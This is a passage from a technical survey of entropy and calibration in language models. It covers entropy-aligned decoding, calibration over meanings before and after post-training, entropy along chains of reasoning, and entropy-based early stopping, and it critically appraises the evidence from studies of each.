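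Cao and colleagues prove that a model can avoid this trade-off in principle. Their method looks at the entropy of the text that would follow each candidate token. If a token has probability p and the expected entropy of everything after it is h, its new probability is proportional to

exp((1 + a) log p − a × h)

where a is a number chosen to minimise log loss. Suppose two tokens each have a probability of 0.5, but one leads to texts with 2 nats of further entropy and the other to texts with 6. With a at 0.1, their probabilities become 0.60 and 0.40. The method corrects the last position first and works backwards. Given sufficiently accurate predictions of future entropy, it brings entropy into line with log loss without raising log loss. But it needs a separate predictor for each token in the vocabulary at each position, so nobody could run it as described.

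Ahmed and Singh developed a version practical enough to run in *Entropy-Aligned Decoding of LMs for Better Writing and Reasoning* (2026). It looks only a limited number of tokens ahead and estimates future entropy only for the few candidates that could still be chosen. They report that it brought entropy close to that of the underlying data, and that language models acting as judges preferred its stories and summaries to those from standard sampling methods. It also did better than those methods on school mathematics, which is stronger evidence because the problems have right answers.

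### Calibration over meanings

Entropy calibration concerns the whole text, including its wording, but someone who asks a factual question cares more about whether the model's confidence in the answer is calibrated. Nakkiran and colleagues test this by grouping answers that have the same meaning and using the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence.

Pretraining scores only tokens, not meanings, so it is not obvious why a base model should be calibrated in this way. Nakkiran and colleagues argue that if a model were miscalibrated, an easy change would lower its log loss.

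Suppose a model is right only 60% of the time when it gives its most likely answer a probability of 70%. It could lower that probability to 60% by multiplying the probability of every string that expresses the answer by 6/7, and of every other string by 4/3. The probabilities still sum to one, and the wordings of each answer keep their relative probabilities. Log loss rises by 0.22 bits on the 60% of questions where the most likely answer is right, and falls by 0.42 bits on the other 40%. On average, it falls by 0.03 bits per question.

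They prove that a model is perfectly calibrated over meanings exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its loss. The adjustment can use the model's confidence but no other information about the question.

Nakkiran and colleagues then assume that pretraining makes any improvement that is easy for the model to learn. This is a weaker assumption than that the model is as good as it could be. Earlier researchers proved something similar in a simpler setting, but no one has proved it for real language models.

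The last step is to show when the adjustment is easy. A model writes one token at a time, so it can lower the probability of all the "Paris" answers only by changing the probabilities of individual tokens. Suppose an answer starting with "Paris" always names Paris, while one starting with "It" does so 90% of the time. The model should multiply the probability of "Paris" by 6/7, or 0.86, and that of "It" by 0.9 × 6/7 + 0.1 × 4/3, or 0.90. To do so, it needs an estimate, before it writes anything, of how likely each opening is to lead to a Paris answer. This estimate doesn't depend on which answer is correct. Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a small calculation could then produce the adjusted probabilities, but they don't prove that training would find that calculation.

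The argument leads to three predictions:

- Base models that answer directly should be calibrated over meanings.
- Models trained on preferences or rewards may not be, because that training doesn't minimise log loss.
- A chain of thought may break calibration, because a model that has to work out an answer can't tell beforehand what the answer will be.

To test them, Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 evaluations on models from the Qwen, Gemma, Mistral and Llama families, with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Two of the four datasets contain mathematics problems, one at school level and the other mostly at competition level. The others are TriviaQA and SimpleQA, the latter a set of factual questions chosen to be hard for OpenAI's models. Every prompt included five worked examples, which showed the model whether to reply with a word or phrase, a full sentence or a chain of thought. The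 models answered each question 50 times at a temperature of 1.

Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, and it made little difference whether they gave a single word or a sentence. Models with a billion parameters or fewer were calibrated too, and calibration error was not correlated with accuracy. A weak model can be calibrated if its answers vary widely on questions it can't answer, because its high entropy then reflects its lack of knowledge.

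Guo and colleagues had found the opposite in image classifiers, which were often badly overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues attribute the difference to how developers decide when to stop training. Classifier developers care mainly about accuracy and often keep training after the log loss on new examples has begun to rise, while language-model developers watch that loss closely and stop before it rises.

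To test the proposed mechanism more directly, the researchers trained small add-ons for five sizes of Qwen2.5 base model, covering all three styles of reply. Each add-on had to predict the model's eventual answer to a school mathematics problem as soon as the model had read the problem. The models were well calibrated where the add-ons predicted well. Predictions were poor for chains of thought and for the smallest model's replies in sentences, and calibration error was high in those cases. All fifteen results come from one dataset and one family of models, so they support the explanation but do not rule out others.

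The results cover only the most probable meaning. Nakkiran and colleagues say that calibration of the whole distribution is too much to expect in general, so the entropy over meanings needn't equal the log loss over meanings, as in the example with probabilities of 0.70, 0.29 and 0.01. They also expect calibration to fail on TruthfulQA, a collection of questions about common misconceptions, because its questions are unlike a typical sample of the training data.

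### Overconfidence after post-training

The instruction-trained models in the same evaluations were often miscalibrated, and usually overconfident. Nakkiran and colleagues say one would expect this from training that maximises a reward.

Suppose a model gets one point for a right answer and none for a wrong one, and its most probable answer has a 70% chance of being right. It gets the highest average score by always giving that answer, just as a forecaster scored by the probability they gave to the actual outcome does best by putting 100% on the most likely one. The reward therefore pushes the model towards giving the same answer every time. If it does, 50 samples will all agree and their entropy will be zero, but across many such questions only 70% of the answers will be right. Log loss doesn't have this problem, because its expected value is lowest when the model's probabilities match the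 true ones.

Training on example answers is different because developers normally use log loss for it, as in pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues compared Mistral 7B with a version trained on example answers and a version that had also gone through direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred one more probable. The DPO version was badly miscalibrated, while the other two were better calibrated. The comparison separates the kinds of training unusually well, but it involves one small model and one set of training choices.

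Researchers had earlier seen the contrast between base and post-trained models on multiple-choice questions, where the probability of each letter can serve directly as a confidence. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) and OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) both found that base models were well calibrated on such questions and that training on human preferences could make their calibration worse. Some of this work also found that larger base models were better calibrated, but Nakkiran and colleagues saw no such improvement when they measured calibration over the meanings of answers.

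All the models in these comparisons date from 2025 or earlier. ProbabilityBench covers models from 2026, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5, but it scores the probabilities they write out, so it does not show whether their token probabilities or repeated answers are calibrated.

Post-training also teaches a model to reply as an assistant in a conversation, and this format may itself affect calibration. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) points out that researchers had tested instruction-trained models only in the chat format. These models often begin with a word like "Certainly", whose probability is a poor guide to whether the answer is right. However, the example-trained version of Mistral had also learned to follow instructions and stayed better calibrated than the DPO version, which is some evidence against format as the main cause.

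The information behind a base model's confidence may survive post-training even when the output no longer reflects it. *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (2026) reports directions in base models' internal activations that correspond to confidence. Shifting the activations of the instruction-trained versions along these directions changed the confidence those models stated in words, in all three families tested. This is evidence about stated confidence, not entropy. If it extends to token probabilities, it would help explain why a correction fitted on cases with known answers can recover good probabilities from badly calibrated ones.

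### Underconfidence with a chain of thought

Base models were calibrated on the mathematics problems when they answered immediately, but using a chain of thought made them underconfident. Instruction-trained models that used a chain of thought were underconfident on the school problems and overconfident on the harder ones.

Underconfidence here means that the most common answer was right more often than its share of the samples would suggest. Suppose a model attempts a problem 50 times, reaches the right answer 30 times and gives a different wrong answer each of the other 20 times. Its confidence is 60% and its entropy over answers is 2.7 bits. If the most common answer is nearly always correct on problems of this kind, confidence in it should be close to 100%, even though these figures suggest considerable uncertainty.

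Whether 60% is a mistake depends on how someone uses the model. The figure is accurate for a person who takes a single attempt, since that attempt will be right 60% of the time, but it is far too low for a person who takes the winner of 50 attempts.

### How post-training concentrates output

Post-training also makes a model's output much more predictable. *Creativity Has Left the Chat* (2024) gives a mean token entropy of 1.48 for a base model and 0.96 for its post-trained version. In *LLM Probability Concentration*, Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025) measured the effect in several model families using the branching factor, which is e raised to the average token entropy in nats. A branching factor of 4 means that the model has, on average, as much choice as it would among four equally likely tokens.

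Post-training typically divided the branching factor by two to five, removing 1 to 2.3 bits of entropy per token. The drop could be much larger at the start of a reply, for example from a branching factor of 12 (3.6 bits) to 1.2 (0.3 bits).

A model with so few plausible next tokens is less affected by how they are sampled. Yang and colleagues raised the temperature from 0.6 to 1 and stopped removing unlikely tokens. On science and mathematics questions, the accuracy of the base Llama-3-70B fell from 78.0% to 63.5%, while that of its instruction-trained version fell only from 78.5% to 75.9%. Smaller models were less stable, with the instruction-trained Llama-3.1-8B falling from 63.0% to 50.5%.

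Yang and colleagues think that post-training mostly steers a model onto low-entropy paths that the base model already had. They had the base Llama-3-70B write replies, but a small instruction-trained model supplied the next word whenever the large model's top probability was low. These words came mostly near the beginning, and the large model's branching factor then fell, although the model itself was unchanged. The opening of a reply can therefore lower entropy in the rest of the reply, even if the opening adds no information about the answer.

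They also measured how much each stage of training contributed, using models whose developers had released the intermediate versions. All the figures are for story writing.

| Model | Effect of training on examples | Effect of preference training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OLMo-2 7B | 42% lower | 21% lower |
| OLMo-2 13B | 15% lower | 26% lower |
| A separate open training project | From 4.05 to 2.35 | From 2.35 to 2.17 |

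In two of the three cases, training on examples reduced the branching factor most, but in the Mistral comparison preference training harmed calibration most. These results suggest that lower entropy does not itself damage calibration, though this inference combines measurements of different models. If the example answers share one style, they are easier to predict than ordinary text, so a model that learns the style should have lower entropy and lower log loss on answers of that kind. According to *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026), researchers had not yet studied how the diversity of a model's tokens relates to its calibration.

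The style argument also helps explain why the same kind of training looks worse in the tests by Cao and colleagues. They compared instruction-trained models with Wikipedia passages, human stories and code, which those models are no longer trained to imitate. A model can have too little entropy when predicting such text and still be calibrated on the questions people ask it.

Cao and colleagues found that entropy rises as a base model writes, while Yang and colleagues found that it usually falls. The most likely reason for the difference is that Yang and colleagues kept only the most probable tokens at each step, up to a combined probability of 0.9. If rare tokens are what derail a text, removing them prevents most of the derailments.

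Yang and colleagues also replaced the start of a text with random tokens to disrupt the models. In both base and post-trained models, the branching factor rose sharply, then fell again as the model kept writing. It also falls in replies to prompts made of random characters, so entropy can decline along a text even when the model has learned nothing about the subject.

### The entropy that remains

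Per-token measurements don't account for reply length, which post-training also changes. In *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026) added up the token entropies over entire replies, including the uncertainty about when the model would stop. They compared base and instruction-trained versions of three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters, using four tasks with 100 prompts each and 100 replies per prompt.

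Entropy per token fell in every comparison. Total entropy also fell for mathematics, code and sentence completion, but not always for stories. In Gemma 3 12B, the equivalent number of choices per token dropped from 8.0 to 2.2, while the total entropy of a story rose from 692 to 892 nats. These figures imply that the average story grew from about 330 tokens to 1,120. The total entropy of a story hardly changed in Qwen3-8B and fell by 64% in Llama 3.1 8B.

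Cheng and colleagues then asked whether replies differ more in meaning when entropy is higher. They embedded each reply and averaged the distances between replies to the same prompt, on a scale from 0 to 1. In a regression that controlled for task, length and model family, a one-standard-deviation increase in entropy per token raised the log-odds of this distance by 0.69 for base models and by 2.01 for instruction-trained ones. For example, the same increase would raise a distance of 0.20 to 0.33 for a base model and to 0.65 for an instruction-trained one.

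This qualifies the claim in *Creativity Has Left the Chat* that low token entropy makes a post-trained model unable to express varied meanings. It would also fit the idea that post-training removes more of the entropy due to wording than of the entropy due to meaning. But at an average level of entropy, the instruction-trained models' replies were still more alike in meaning than the base models'.

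The steeper slope may have another cause. Instruction-trained models mostly have lower entropies than base models. If differences in meaning grow quickly at first and then level off as entropy rises, models with lower entropies will have a steeper slope regardless of how they were trained. Cheng and colleagues got similar results with other regressions and other measures of meaning, which makes this explanation less likely. They describe their findings as correlations and don't claim to know the cause.

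Entropy doesn't directly measure whether a reply is true. A post-trained model's entropy could closely follow differences in meaning, and even rank questions well by how likely the model is to be wrong, but still be too low on all of them.

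## Entropy measured along chains of reasoning

A reasoning model can write thousands of tokens before it answers, each with its own entropy. If low entropy is a sign of being right, chains of thought that end in a right answer should have lower entropy, at least in places, than those that end in a wrong one. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 compare the two, mostly on mathematics problems, and their results conflict.

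### Where entropy peaks

Most tokens in a chain of thought are nearly certain. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) had Alibaba's reasoning model Qwen3-8B answer the 2024 and 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and calculated the entropy of more than a million tokens. About half were below 0.01 nats, and only a fifth were above 0.672, which is close to the 0.69 nats of a fair coin toss.

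The common tokens with the highest average entropy were mostly words that open or connect steps, such as "wait", "however", "because" and "suppose". Those with the lowest were word endings and pieces of code and formulas. Wang and colleagues call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the reasoning can branch there. To test this, they changed the temperature separately for tokens with entropy above 0.672 nats and for the rest. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens hurt the scores much more than lowering it at the others. Raising it at the high-entropy tokens worked far better than raising it at the others, where a higher temperature could turn the output into nonsense.

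In the reinforcement learning used to train most reasoning models, a model attempts each problem several times and a program checks the answers. An update then makes the tokens of successful attempts more probable and those of failed attempts less probable. Wang and colleagues also trained three Qwen3 base models this way on about 17,000 mathematics problems, once with updates from every token and once with updates from only the 20% with the highest entropy in each batch. The table gives the percentage of problems solved, averaged over 16 attempts, first with all tokens and then with the top 20%.

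| Base model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Average of six tests |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3 → 34.6 | 25.4 → 26.3 | 53.7 → 54.2 |
| Qwen3-14B | 45.2 → 50.4 | 38.1 → 42.9 | 61.4 → 64.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 55.8 → 63.5 | 45.6 → 56.7 | 66.6 → 70.7 |

When they trained the smallest model on the other 80% of tokens instead, its performance fell substantially.

The gains are less dramatic than they look, because the two AIME papers set each year have only 30 problems in total, and the largest model's gains amount to two or three of them. The way updates work also explains part of the result. An update changes a chosen token's logit in proportion to one minus its probability, so the change is 500 times smaller for a token with a probability of 0.999 than for one with a probability of 0.5. Leaving out near-certain tokens should therefore make little difference. That doesn't explain why the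 larger models did better without them. Wang and colleagues tentatively attribute this to wider exploration during training.

The experiment shows that a model learns much of what it learns about reasoning at the forks, but it doesn't show that a fork means the reasoning is going wrong. Token entropy depends on the distribution before the model picks a token, so two chains with the same text up to a fork have the same entropy there and can differ only afterward, even if one reaches the right answer and the other a wrong one. "Wait" is a high-entropy word, but it often appears when the reasoning so far is correct. Kim and colleagues had GPT-5 check 320 responses in which reasoning models voiced doubt without having met an explicit error. On average, the reasoning up to that point was wrong in only 24% of them.

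Averaging entropy over a whole chain hides the uncertainty at individual forks. In a chain of 10,000 tokens, about 2,000 will have entropy above the threshold if the proportion is similar to Qwen3-8B's. Suppose the answer depends on just one of them, a choice of method. If the entropy of that choice rises from 0.1 to 0.69 nats, the mean for the chain rises by about 0.00006 nats, far less than it would vary with the style of the prose.

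Looking at single tokens doesn't solve the problem, because many forks are only about wording. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example in which a Llama model tracks football players who swap positions. Alice is right midfielder and swaps with Claire, so Claire should become right midfielder, but the model writes "left". These were its probabilities at that word and at the start of its closing sentence:

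| Position | Most likely tokens | Entropy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Start of the closing sentence | "At" 0.252, "After" 0.222, "Now" 0.173 | at least 1.35 nats |
| Claire's new position | "left" 0.773, "right" 0.222 | about 0.56 nats |

The entropies are calculated from the probabilities, with all other tokens grouped as one. The choice between "At" and "After" does not affect the answer, yet its entropy is more than twice that of the mistake. A threshold of 0.672 nats would therefore flag this harmless choice and miss the mistake, although that threshold comes from another model.

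Wen and colleagues then tested how well various measures locate the first wrong step in 300 faulty responses. With a cut at the top 10%, token entropy scored between 0.10 and 0.25, depending on the model, the task and whether they used the mean or the maximum. Their own method scored between 0.34 and 0.45. It slightly alters the numbers that represent the earlier tokens, in the direction that makes the whole response less probable, and records how far each token's probability falls. A simpler version with random changes also separates the two words in the example. In one trial, the probability of "left" fell from 0.773 to 0.696, while that of "At" hardly changed.

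### Right and wrong chains compared

Three studies from 2026 compare token entropy in right and wrong reasoning on competition problems. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues found higher entropy where the reasoning goes wrong (*Dissecting Failure Dynamics in Large Language Model Reasoning*). Jiang, Wang and colleagues found that entropy falls more sharply in chains that reach the right answer (*ERR+*). Kim and colleagues, however, found that it falls at similar rates in right and wrong solutions.

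| Study | Models | Problems | How entropy was averaged | Evidence for the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Zhu and colleagues | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | AMC and AIME | Over each segment between blank lines | p < 0.001, no effect size |
| Jiang and colleagues | Reasoning models | AIME 2024 | Over all tokens so far (a running mean) | Curves, no test |
| Kim and colleagues | Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | By reasoning step | Curves, no test |

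The task is unlikely to explain the disagreement, since all three used competition mathematics and two used the same 30 problems.

The spike that Zhu and colleagues found is compatible with the similar curves that Kim and colleagues found, and the unit of measurement explains part of the difference. Zhu and colleagues had Gemini 3 Pro judge every segment, and people checked its judgments. A segment counted as invalid if it introduced an error that prevented the right answer. Later segments that followed logically from the error could still count as valid, and 43.5% of the chains they plotted had exactly one invalid segment. A wrong chain can therefore have a single spike and otherwise look like a right one. If one segment in sixty has twice the usual entropy, the mean for the chain rises by less than 2%. Averaging the curves of many chains would blur the spike further, because it comes at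 a different place in each.

The spike is also weaker evidence than the p-value suggests. More than 85% of first errors came in the first 30% of the chain, and Yang and colleagues found that entropy usually falls as a model writes. Early segments may therefore have higher entropy whether or not they contain errors, which would raise the average for invalid segments. Zhu and colleagues partly address this by comparing the segment where the error starts with its neighbours, and they still find the spike. But because errors are rare, a detector could raise many false alarms. In a chain of sixty segments with one error, a threshold that catches 80% of errors and flags 10% of valid segments would produce about seven false alarms for every error caught.

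The findings of Jiang and colleagues are harder to reconcile with those of Kim and colleagues. The running mean alone can't explain the difference. Wrong chains are usually longer, so if entropy fell at the same rate per step in correct and wrong chains, the wrong ones would finish with lower running means, but Jiang and colleagues found that they finished with higher ones.

A more promising explanation is that the models differed. Jiang and colleagues studied models trained to reason at length, while Kim and colleagues plotted a mathematics model and a base model without such training. In Kim and colleagues' tests, models without it corrected themselves in under 1% of responses and rarely voiced doubt. Of the wrong responses from five such models, 58% had collapsed into repetition, loops, invented facts or a change of subject. Repetitive text has low entropy, so it would lower the curve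 for wrong solutions. A reasoning model that gets stuck is more likely to write "wait" and try something else, which keeps entropy up. On AIME 2024, the smallest of three related reasoning models wrote "wait" 75% more often than the largest, which was also the most accurate. None of the three studies ran the same measurement on both kinds of model, so this explanation is untested.

Differences between problems could also produce this result. Jiang and colleagues pooled all the chains for AIME 2024 before dividing them into right and wrong. If hard problems raise the entropy of every attempt, the wrong chains will have higher entropy on average because more of them come from hard problems. Entropy could then identify the harder problem without helping to choose among answers to it, as in Zhou and colleagues' example of two pooled questions. Jiang and colleagues also plot one right and one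 wrong attempt at the same problem, but a single pair could differ by chance. The opposing evidence is also weak. The two models that Kim and colleagues plotted solved at most five of the 30 problems in separate runs, so their curves for right solutions probably come from very few problems.

Jiang and colleagues describe the pattern differently, as more frequent and larger drops in entropy from one token to the next. These drops don't necessarily produce a steep overall decline, because rises can offset them. The total of the drops in a chain minus the total of the rises must equal the first token's entropy minus the last token's. That difference is at most a few nats, while the drops alone can add up to hundreds. Over thousands of tokens, the total drops and total rises are nearly equal, as Jiang and colleagues found in their trained models. A large total of drops therefore mostly shows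 that entropy fluctuates, as it would in a chain with many forks.

### Shape, level and timing

Researchers can also track the entropy of the final answer instead of the next token. In *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability*, Zhao (2026) had Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct write one chain of reasoning for each of 300 problems from GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic questions. After every step, the model finished the solution five times from that point, and Zhao calculated the entropy of the five answers. A chain counts as monotone if this entropy never rises by more than 0.01 nats from one step to the next.

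| Test | Accuracy of monotone chains | Accuracy of other chains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GSM8K, 300 problems | 68.8% | 46.8% |
| GSM8K, all 1,319 problems | 93.2% | 81.7% |
| MATH-500, competition-style problems | 63.7% | 30.4% |
| GSM8K, 300 problems, with Mistral 7B | 72.3% | 37.6% |

The fall in entropy from the first step to the last had almost no correlation with correctness (−0.06) and was slightly larger in wrong chains. Zhao concludes that the shape of the entropy curve matters rather than the size of the fall.

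The results show that chains in which answer entropy rises are less often correct. On the whole of GSM8K, accuracy fell from 93% for chains with no rises to 86% with one and 72% with two. It is much less clear whether the shape of the entropy curve is a better guide than its level. Zhao compares the measures by keeping the best 221 of the 300 chains under each, because 221 chains were monotone. Monotonicity then gives 68.8% accuracy and the entropy at the last step gives 65.2%, a difference of eight answers. Averaged over every possible cut-off, the error rate is 0.311 for monotonicity, 0.313 for last-step entropy and 0.310 for simply preferring shorter chains.

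The shape of a chain's entropy also overlaps with its level. A chain whose five answers agree after every step has zero entropy throughout and counts as monotone, so the monotone group includes the problems on which the model showed no uncertainty. With five samples, one different answer raises the entropy from 0 to 0.50 nats, so chance alone can move a chain into the non-monotone group. This is more likely in longer chains, although Zhao found that the association persisted after controlling for length.

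The size of the effect is uncertain too. Three repeats with different random seeds gave gaps of 5 to 14 points, all smaller than the 22-point gap in the main result. The figures also imply an overall accuracy of 63% on the 300 GSM8K problems but nearly 90% on the full set. Chance can't explain such a difference in a random sample, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

Zhao also reports that confidence based on token probabilities becomes worse calibrated as reasoning proceeds, with calibration error rising from 0.19 at the first step to 0.31 at the eighth. But this confidence was between 0.80 and 0.82 for every problem at the first step, and its average stayed about the same later. The error at each step is therefore roughly the gap between 0.81 and the accuracy of the chains that reach that step. Only long chains reach an eighth step, and they are less often right,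 so the error would rise even if the model's confidence never changed.

In *How Language Models Fail*, Thoria, Jafari and colleagues (2026) support using the level of uncertainty to predict errors. They calculated five measures from the probabilities at each token, including entropy and the gap between the two most likely tokens. They took the mean and maximum of each measure over the first 128 tokens of a chain, then over the first 256, and so on up to 2,048 and the full chain. A simple classifier used the ten numbers from each length to predict whether the answer was wrong. They scored it by the area under the precision–recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect classifier and equals the share of wrong answers for one that guesses.

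Thoria and colleagues ran this on models from Llama 3.1 8B to Gemini 2.5 Pro, with questions in mathematics, science and programming, and kept 23 combinations of model and test. In 14 of them, some early part of the chain predicted failure better than the whole chain did. For Gemma 4 31B on programming problems, the first 256 tokens scored 0.43 and the full chain 0.37. They call these cases committed failures, because they think the model settles on a wrong path early and the rest of the chain is noise. In the other nine, which they call persistent uncertainty, the full chain predicted failure best or about as well as any part. For Llama 3.1 8B on MATH-500, the score rose from 0.80 after 400 tokens to 0.82 for the full chain.

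The distinction is plausible and would explain why no single way of averaging works everywhere, but the evidence for it is weak. The average advantage of the early part in the 14 committed cases was only 0.013. Thoria and colleagues count it as a successful prediction that all 14 differences were positive, but they had to be, because a combination counted as committed only if its best early window beat the full chain. With up to six windows to choose from, one will often win by luck. The labels also apply to combinations of model and test, so the method doesn't detect commitment in individual chains. Neither the model nor the task alone determines the label. GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, had committed failures on MATH-500 and the programming problems but persistent uncertainty on GSM8K and a set of graduate-level science questions.

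Thoria and colleagues state that the magnitude of their measures is more predictive than shape, contrary to Zhao, but none of their tables compares magnitude with shape. The two claims may not conflict, because Zhao measured entropy over final answers, step by step, while Thoria and colleagues measured it over next tokens, from the start of the chain. A model can become more certain of its answer at every step while its token entropy rises and falls with the wording.

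### A confident chain with a wrong answer

In an invented example, a model is asked for the average speed of a car that drives 60 km to a town at 30 km/h and returns by the same road at 60 km/h. The model reasons in five steps, each with one decision that matters. To keep the arithmetic simple, each decision has a single alternative, which always leads to the same other answer.

| Step | Probability | Entropy of the decision (bits) | Entropy of the final answer afterwards (bits) |
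| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The speeds are 30 and 60 km/h. | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0.26 |
| To find the average, add them and divide by two. | 0.97 | 0.19 | 0.11 |
| 30 + 60 = 90. | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.09 |
| 90 ÷ 2 = 45. | 0.998 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| The average speed is 45 km/h. | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 |

The right answer is 40 km/h, because the car takes three hours to drive 120 km. Only the second step is wrong, and the arithmetic after it is correct. None of the following entropy measures detects the error. The five decisions have a total entropy of 0.40 bits. If the chain has forty tokens and the other thirty-five have zero entropy, the mean is 0.01 bits per token. The highest value, 0.19 bits, is a fifth of the threshold for a forking token. The entropy of the final answer starts at 0.30 bits and falls at every step, so the chain is monotone by Zhao's rule.

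Now suppose the model is less sure of the method and gives the wrong one a probability of 0.7 and the right one 0.3. The entropy at the second step is 0.88 bits, so it spikes at the error, as Zhu and colleagues would expect. Restarting from the end of the first step could then rescue the solution. In their tests, more than 20% of failed chains reached a right answer in at least one new attempt from just before the error. But the spike is the same when the model happens to choose the right method, because the entropy is computed from the same distribution.

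### Entropy over the final answer

If token entropy falls short because it measures the next word, measuring the entropy of the answer as the reasoning grows should help. Guo (2025), in *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction*, tried this on MATH, a set of competition-style problems in seven subjects. GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-32B wrote the solutions. A separate model, Qwen3-8B, read each solution one step at a time, followed by the true answer, and Guo averaged that model's token entropy over the answer.

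On average, this entropy fell steadily in solutions that reached the correct answer. In incorrect solutions, it mostly stayed flat or rose in the subjects where the models did worst. In easier subjects it could fall, but it stayed above the curve for correct solutions. These curves separate correct from incorrect solutions more clearly than those in the token-entropy studies, though Guo too reports averages without effect sizes, and pools different problems within a subject.

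The method can't be used as it stands because it needs the true answer. There is also reason to doubt that it measures certainty about the answer. Guo calculated the log loss on the true answer from the same distributions and found no consistent difference between right and wrong solutions. The loss was often lower after wrong reasoning, which means Qwen3-8B gave the true answer a higher probability. If the faulty solutions had pushed the model toward a wrong answer, the loss should have risen. The answer directly follows an unfinished solution, so some of the entropy at its first token may come from the possibility that another sentence of reasoning comes next.

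A model can report its own intermediate answers instead. *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) measured the entropy of the answers Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 gave after each step on 100 problems. Entropy was high at first, then dropped abruptly and stayed low. More capable models reached the drop in fewer steps. The paper treats the low-entropy phase as convergence on a solution, but the car example shows that a model can converge on a wrong answer in the same way.

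The reason is visible in the mathematics. Guo defines the usefulness of a chain of reasoning as the entropy of the answer given the question alone, minus its entropy given the question and the chain. Averaged over all the chains a model might write, this is the mutual information between chain and answer:

H(answer) = H(answer given chain) + I(answer; chain)

All three terms are for a given question. By the end of a chain the model has usually stated its conclusion, so the first term on the right is close to zero whether the conclusion is true or false. The uncertainty is then in the second term, which depends on which chain the model wrote. If the other steps are certain in the version of the car problem with a 0.7 chance of the wrong method, the answer has an entropy of 0.88 bits before the model starts and zero after any complete chain. The reasoning provides 0.88 bits of information about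 which answer the model will give, but none about whether that answer is correct.

The direct comparisons fit this account. In Zhao's set of 300 problems, the average log-probability of the tokens in the first step had a correlation of 0.17 with correctness. Low answer entropy at the last step did no better, with a correlation of only 0.09. Comparing answers across separate chains works much better than measuring a single chain. Thoria and colleagues had three models answer 198 graduate-level science questions 15 times each. The share of answers that agreed predicted failure with a score of about 0.78, compared with about 0.42 for the token measures from one chain. Adding the token measures to agreement raised the score by another 0.03 to 0.05, too little to rule out chance with so few questions. Agreement can reveal uncertainty that doesn't show in a single finished chain, but only if the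 model's chains reach different answers, and in the original car problem about 95% of them would end at 45 km/h.

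## What happens when systems act on entropy

The studies so far compared entropy with correctness after a model had finished. Systems that act on entropy provide a more practical test. If low entropy means that more reasoning wouldn't improve an answer, a system can stop when entropy is low and save computation without losing accuracy. Extra effort should help most where entropy is high, if those are the places where a model is unsure. Another test is to lower a model's entropy directly through training. Such training provides no information about which answers are right, so it should not by itself create knowledge.

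### Stopping early

Sharma and Chopra (2025), in *Think Just Enough*, let models reason in up to four rounds of at most 8,192 tokens each. Their rule decides after the first round whether to continue:

1. Collect a few questions with known answers. They say that five to ten are enough.
2. Have the model answer each question in one round. At every token, take the 20 most probable tokens, rescale their probabilities to add up to one and calculate the entropy. Then average over the whole reply.
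3. Average these figures over the replies that were right. The result is the threshold.
4. For a new question, run one round and calculate its mean entropy. If it is at or below the threshold, return the answer. Otherwise, let the model continue.

They tested the rule on three models, using the 2024 and 2025 AIME competition papers and GPQA, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. They report that it reduced computation by 27% to 50.5%, with no loss of accuracy compared with running all four rounds. The table of these results leaves out AIME 2025 and adds Llama 3.3 70B, an instruction-trained model without the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models.

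| Model | Questions | Mean entropy when right (bits) | Mean entropy when wrong (bits) | Reported saving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-30B | AIME 2024 | 0.244 | 0.447 | 43.3% |
| Qwen3-30B | GPQA | 0.403 | 0.558 | 50.5% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | AIME 2024 | 0.468 | 0.706 | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | GPQA | 0.576 | 0.728 | 40% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | AIME 2024 | 0.720 | 0.990 | 36.7% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | GPQA | 0.864 | 1.025 | 38% |
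| Llama 3.3 70B | GPQA | 0.242 | 0.255 | none |

No single threshold would work for every model. On AIME 2024, GPT-OSS-20B has higher entropy when it is right than Qwen3 has when it is wrong. The right threshold also depends on the questions. If Qwen3's entropies are roughly normally distributed, its AIME threshold would stop about 4% of its wrong AIME answers, while its GPQA threshold would stop about 35%.

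In Llama 3.3 70B, the difference in entropy between right and wrong answers was small enough to be chance (p = 0.23). Sharma and Chopra conclude that the signal emerges from advanced post-training. That is possible, but Llama differs from the other models in many other ways. Sharma and Chopra also report its results only on GPQA, where the other three models showed a weaker signal than on AIME 2024. Farquhar and colleagues found that string entropy predicted errors in older chat models, although on short factual answers.

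The savings are probably smaller than reported. The AIME savings in the main results are all multiples of 1/30, and each AIME set has 30 problems, so these figures seem to be the share of questions that stopped early. A question that stops early still uses its first round, so with four rounds of equal length, stopping 40% of the questions would save only 30% of the tokens. The results are also inconsistent. For Qwen3 on AIME 2024, a comparison of several threshold rules shows a 24% saving for this same rule, and for GPT-OSS-20B it shows a two-point drop in accuracy where the main results show none. One AIME problem is worth 3.3 points, so the tests could easily miss a small loss.

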